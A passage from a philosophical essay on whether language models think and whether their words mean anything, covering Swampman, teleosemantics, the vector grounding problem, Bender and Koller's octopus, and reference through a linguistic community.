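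This could make a model's goals shallower or less stable than a person's. But an aim that someone else chose can still guide reasoning. A pupil may do algebra only because a teacher set it, and the steps follow from one another just as they would if the pupil loved algebra. Unlike working out how many apples are left, reasoning about what to do requires something to count as a reason for acting, so it may depend on having goals of some kind.

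### What people get from one another

The strongest case for treating a model's training like human inheritance and upbringing is that people also get most of their concepts and methods from others. Modern humans evolved a few hundred thousand years ago and, as far as anyone knows, had much the same brains long before written numerals, algebra or proofs existed. A teenager can now learn calculus in a year because mathematicians spent centuries developing it and wrote it down.

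People also learn many ways of reasoning from others, such as looking for a counterexample, testing one change at a time, or drawing a diagram. Few of them could have invented these methods alone. A cook who learned subtraction at school is still thinking when subtracting 20 from 23, so using a method learned from others can count as one's own thinking. On this view, learning from others makes human thinking so powerful, and pretraining gives a model an unusually large amount of it.

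Culture can't fully explain human reasoning. Infants solve simple problems before they can talk, and people with severe aphasia can still reason. Someone also had to invent subtraction before anyone could teach it. And a parrot can spend years in a classroom without learning long division, so a pupil who learns it must start with something the parrot lacks. People get much of this from their genome, while a model has to get it from its network's design, its learning method and what it has already learned from other text.

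People also receive culture differently from models. An adult teaching a child a word may point at the thing, follow the child's gaze and correct mistakes. Blind children learn language too, so sight isn't essential, but they still learn it from people who respond to them. A model in pretraining gets the written results of such exchanges without taking part in any. It may learn how people talk about a thing without having the experience that first gave them a reason to talk about it.

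The case from culture does show that reasoning can be learned from others and still be real. One pupil may have only memorised the steps of long division, while another understands them. Both learned the method from a teacher, so we would tell them apart by what they can do with it, such as spotting an error or adapting it to a new problem.

### Which differences would rule out thought?

Most of the differences between a model's training and a person's inheritance and upbringing help explain what models do well or badly. A model knows so much partly because it has read trillions of tokens. It may need so much text because it lacks innate structure and doesn't learn by acting. It forgets a conversation because its weights are frozen after training. None of these differences shows that a model can't think, because a person who learns slowly, feels no hunger or can't form new memories may still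 reason well about the problem in front of them.

One could object that no person has all these limitations at once, and that a system with all of them might not think even if a person with any one of them does. That is possible, but the objector would have to identify what the combination takes away. If it is the ability to draw inferences or to keep track of what a problem is about, researchers can test for that in the model, however the model was trained.

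Some theories hold that a system's history is essential to thought. Innateness and data efficiency are unlikely to be the essential part, since they concern how a system gets an ability and how quickly. History more plausibly matters to what a system's words and internal states are about, because some philosophers hold that a state gets its content from the process that selected it.

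## Could a system's history decide whether its words mean anything?

Donald Davidson held that nothing can think without the right kind of past. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp and moves into Davidson's house without anyone noticing a difference. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English and appears to write philosophy.

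Davidson still thinks there is one. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. He can't mean "house" by the sound he makes, because he never learned the word. Davidson concludes that Swampman means nothing by his sounds and has no thoughts. He allows that even something that arose by accident or was built by engineers could think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history with the things around him.

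The point about memory is hard to deny, and history sometimes settles what a thing is about. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a photograph of one identical twin is of that twin and not the other, although it looks equally like both. But these points fall well short of showing that Swampman has no thoughts. He certainly seems to be subtracting when, asked to take 20 from 23, he says 3. He would have said 4 if the first number had been 24, and he can explain his working.

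### What a state is supposed to track

Teleosemantics, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske helped develop in the 1980s, gives a more systematic reason to care about history. It starts from the fact that a state about something can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. Millière and Buckner explain that if the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees. The frog could then never mistake a bee for a fly.

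On a teleosemantic theory, the state is about what it has the *function* of tracking, which it gets from selection. Frogs with the state caught more flies and left more offspring, so the state is supposed to indicate flies, and responding to a bee is an error. Learning within one lifetime can also give a state its function. A state doesn't have to be right most of the time to have one. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a miss.

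Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of his states is supposed to track anything. Strictly speaking, his heart isn't supposed to pump blood either. Many philosophers take this as a refutation of the view that meaning depends on history, because a creature with all of Davidson's abilities plainly thinks. Someone who had talked philosophy with Swampman for a week and then learned that lightning had created him would be astonished, but would probably still believe they had been talking to someone.

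Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that our reactions to such a strange case are a poor guide. They want to explain how the states of actual animals came to be about things, and that explanation needn't fit every creature we can imagine. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of actual animals. It helps less when someone uses the theory to deny that an unusual system thinks, because the theory then has to be right about unusual cases.

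### Two identical files

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 billion weights and stores each weight as 16 bits. Someone else flips a coin 32 billion times, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and happens to get exactly the same file. The chance of this is

1 / 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 to the power of 9.6 billion

so it will never happen. But like Block's lookup table, it only has to be possible.

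Given the same prompt and the same random choices of tokens, the two models produce the same words. Both calculate that 23 − 20 = 3 and that nine apples are left. If researchers swap a state for "spider" with one for "ant", both models' answers change from 8 to 6. No experiment on the two files could show which model was trained. If present causal roles determine whether a system thinks, either both models think or neither does. On a teleosemantic theory, however, the trained model's states may be about apples and spiders while the other's are about nothing.

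The second file might soon have a history. If developers keep and copy it because it gives correct answers, they are selecting it for that, and its states can start to acquire functions. This resembles Davidson's remark that Swampman needs time. But nothing in the file changes when this happens, and the model works out its next answer exactly as before.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to drop history. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a causal history.) On this view, a model's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it for, and the function of each part is whatever it contributes to that. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and an internal state helps by tracking a fact, then tracking that fact is the state's function, however the state arose. A state can have a function even if nobody knows the state exists.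 Similarly, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater, and tiny mineral structures had the function of helping it do so, although the builders didn't know about them.

This fits the way researchers talk about representations, since they usually want to explain how a model does its present tasks. But it makes content depend on what users want. The same state could be about real events when a user asks for the news and about nothing real when they ask for a story. Searle could accept this kind of meaning and say it belongs to the users, like the meaning of the 4 that a computer prints.

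| What gives a state its content | Trained file | Coin-flip file | What a defender has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its present causal role | Has content if the role is right | The same | That a causal role can settle what a state is about |
| What selection favoured it for | Has content if training favoured tracking the world | No content until selection begins | That a difference with no effect on how a system now works can decide whether it thinks |
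| What people use the system for | Has content if the use depends on facts | The same, once people use it that way | That meaning can depend on users and still be the model's own |

### What training selects for

A theory based on history doesn't automatically rule out language models, because actual models have been shaped by selection during training. Goldstein and Levinstein think training resembles evolution closely enough to give a model's states functions. Mutations are random and changes to weights aren't, but evolution and training both set a standard for what the resulting system is supposed to do.

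That standard depends on what the training rewards. Take the popular myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Suppose 60% of the texts that raise the question go on to say it's true, and 40% say it's false. Pretraining then favours a model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The facts about brains affect this training only by influencing what people write. Training on ratings favours the answer that raters prefer, which is the correct one if they look it up and the myth if they already believe it. Training that compares answers with a reliable source favours the correct answer.

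All three kinds of training favour 3 as the answer to 23 − 20, so it is hard to say whether the state that produces the 3 has the function of tracking the difference between two numbers, the text that usually comes next, or what raters like to read. Teleosemantics has the same difficulty with animals. A toad's hunting state helped its ancestors catch flies, but it responds to anything small, dark and moving, and philosophers disagree about whether it represents flies or small, dark, moving things.

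### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, who thinks computers can only simulate cognition, once asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese words and never to the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors inside a language model. They separate five things that people mean by "grounding" and argue that only one of them matters here, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. (Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees about that but thinks the problem remains unsolved.)

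The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Text can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing carry information about rain. Most people also know about enriched uranium only second-hand, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

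The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training after pretraining, in which developers reward a model for answers that are true as well as helpful. The model's success then depends on the facts, and training keeps the states that help it get them right. A state that leads to a false answer has failed at its function, so it can misrepresent the world rather than merely lead to a wrong token prediction.

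The teleosemantic case is weakest where human raters supply the rewards, because they can only reward what seems true to them. If raters share a mistake, training favours states that track the mistake. Rewards from a program that checks sums or runs code, like those for DeepSeek-R1, avoid this problem because they depend on whether the answer is correct. The case is therefore stronger for a model's arithmetic than for its statements about history. Its defenders must show that training favoured states *because* they track facts, and not because they track something that usually goes with the facts.

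Predicting text could also be enough by itself if tracking the world is a good way to do it. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept this for board games, where a network like Othello-GPT predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea more widely. Natural selection often works this way in animals. It favored frogs that left more offspring, and tracking flies helped them do that.

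Adding a camera to a language model doesn't automatically give its words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect words with sights and movements but would still only be predicting recordings. They say much the same of CLIP, a real model that learned to match pictures with captions, and conclude that it isn't grounded, although some text-only chatbots are. This seems inconsistent, because if learning to predict a game's moves can favour internal states that track the board, learning to match captions could favour states that track dogs.

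In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might be about features of the world that don't match any human concept, because its training was so unlike our past. They also stress that having states with content isn't the same as having a mind. One reader objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers for success. A teleosemanticist can accept that a controller's states represent something, because reasoning requires much more than that.

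### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands, messaging each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in one person's place. This works for small talk. Then the other person invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. Later, they ask how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "bear" refers to.

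This now looks weak as a prediction about language models. A model has read a great deal about bears, sticks and levers, while the octopus has only overheard two people chatting. Models can also work with things they have never read about, such as the languages that Zimmerman and colleagues invented. But Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. On that definition, the octopus could give excellent advice about the bear and still mean nothing by it.

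Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus represents. They suggest that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers only on the symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The transformers' internal activity came to represent how probable each hidden state was. So a system can learn about something from its effects on text. It is less clear that this is enough to make a word refer to a particular thing, since two different processes could produce the same symbols.

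### Reference through a community

Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word's reference doesn't depend on what the speaker knows. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Even so, she has said something false about Peano. The name refers to him because she got it from people who used it for him.

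Mandelkern and Linzen say the same of language models. The text a model learns from is more than a set of shapes, because people have used its words to refer to things. If the octopus picks up "coconut" from the islanders, its word could refer to coconuts too.

This theory also uses history to distinguish the two identical files. The trained model got the word "Paris" from people who were writing about Paris. The coin-flip model didn't get it from anyone, so its "Paris" is like a word that an ant happens to trace in the sand. But once a user types "Paris" in a conversation, the coin-flip model can pick the word up from the user.

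Kripke thought that borrowing a name also requires an intention. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when calling the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a very slight intention is enough, to speak as part of a community, and that nobody has shown that models can't have it. Others think a name can be borrowed without this intention. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can replace it, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, and that Pepp thinks people can pass a name on by mechanical repetition.

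Even a correct theory of how words refer can't show by itself whether a model thinks. A photocopy of a book contains meaningful sentences, but the photocopier isn't thinking. Goldstein and Levinstein give the opposite case of someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language. One can doubt that the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but not that the person has thoughts.

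### Meaning without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it's the animal, but everyone else can see it's a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so what she intended must help determine what "bat" meant. They think this applies to every word, not just ambiguous ones, because a string of letters could mean anything until someone uses it according to the conventions of a particular language. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in Britain and another in Canada.

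The intention needn't be conscious or elaborate. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that ambiguity is a problem for purely causal theories. Millions of people are named Muhammad. If a model's use of the name referred to whoever was its main source in the training text, a bank's chatbot might refer to a famous boxer when it told a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to that simple theory, but a defender can say that the reference comes from the conversation, where the customer gave his name.

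In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only before the first layer. Attention then brings in the context, so "bat" can get one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. If one of those vectors leads the model to write that bats are flying mammals, it plays much the same role as Sita's concept. Researchers could test this by replacing that vector with the other one, as they replaced "spider" with "ant".

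They also object that models pick their tokens partly at random and learn only to predict tokens. The randomness doesn't rule out an intention, since a person may choose arbitrarily between two ways of saying something and still intend to say it. And training a model to predict tokens doesn't imply that its states track only tokens.

A better argument for the second premise is that even a vector specific to the animal could stand for many things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meanings.

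The meanings probably could not differ so much while all the statistics stayed the same. People write about umbrellas near "rain" because rain makes them wet, so for English* to have the same statistics, its speakers would need a world with matching patterns. If they had one, Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the two models' words refer to different things because the words came from different communities, as Kripke's theory would predict.

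Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need to defend the claim that nothing inside a model is about bats, and the ambiguity of "bat" can't establish that. Their opponents can attack the first premise by showing that a word can refer without any intention behind it, or the second by showing that a model's states are about things in the world. Only the second argument would bear directly on whether the model thinks.
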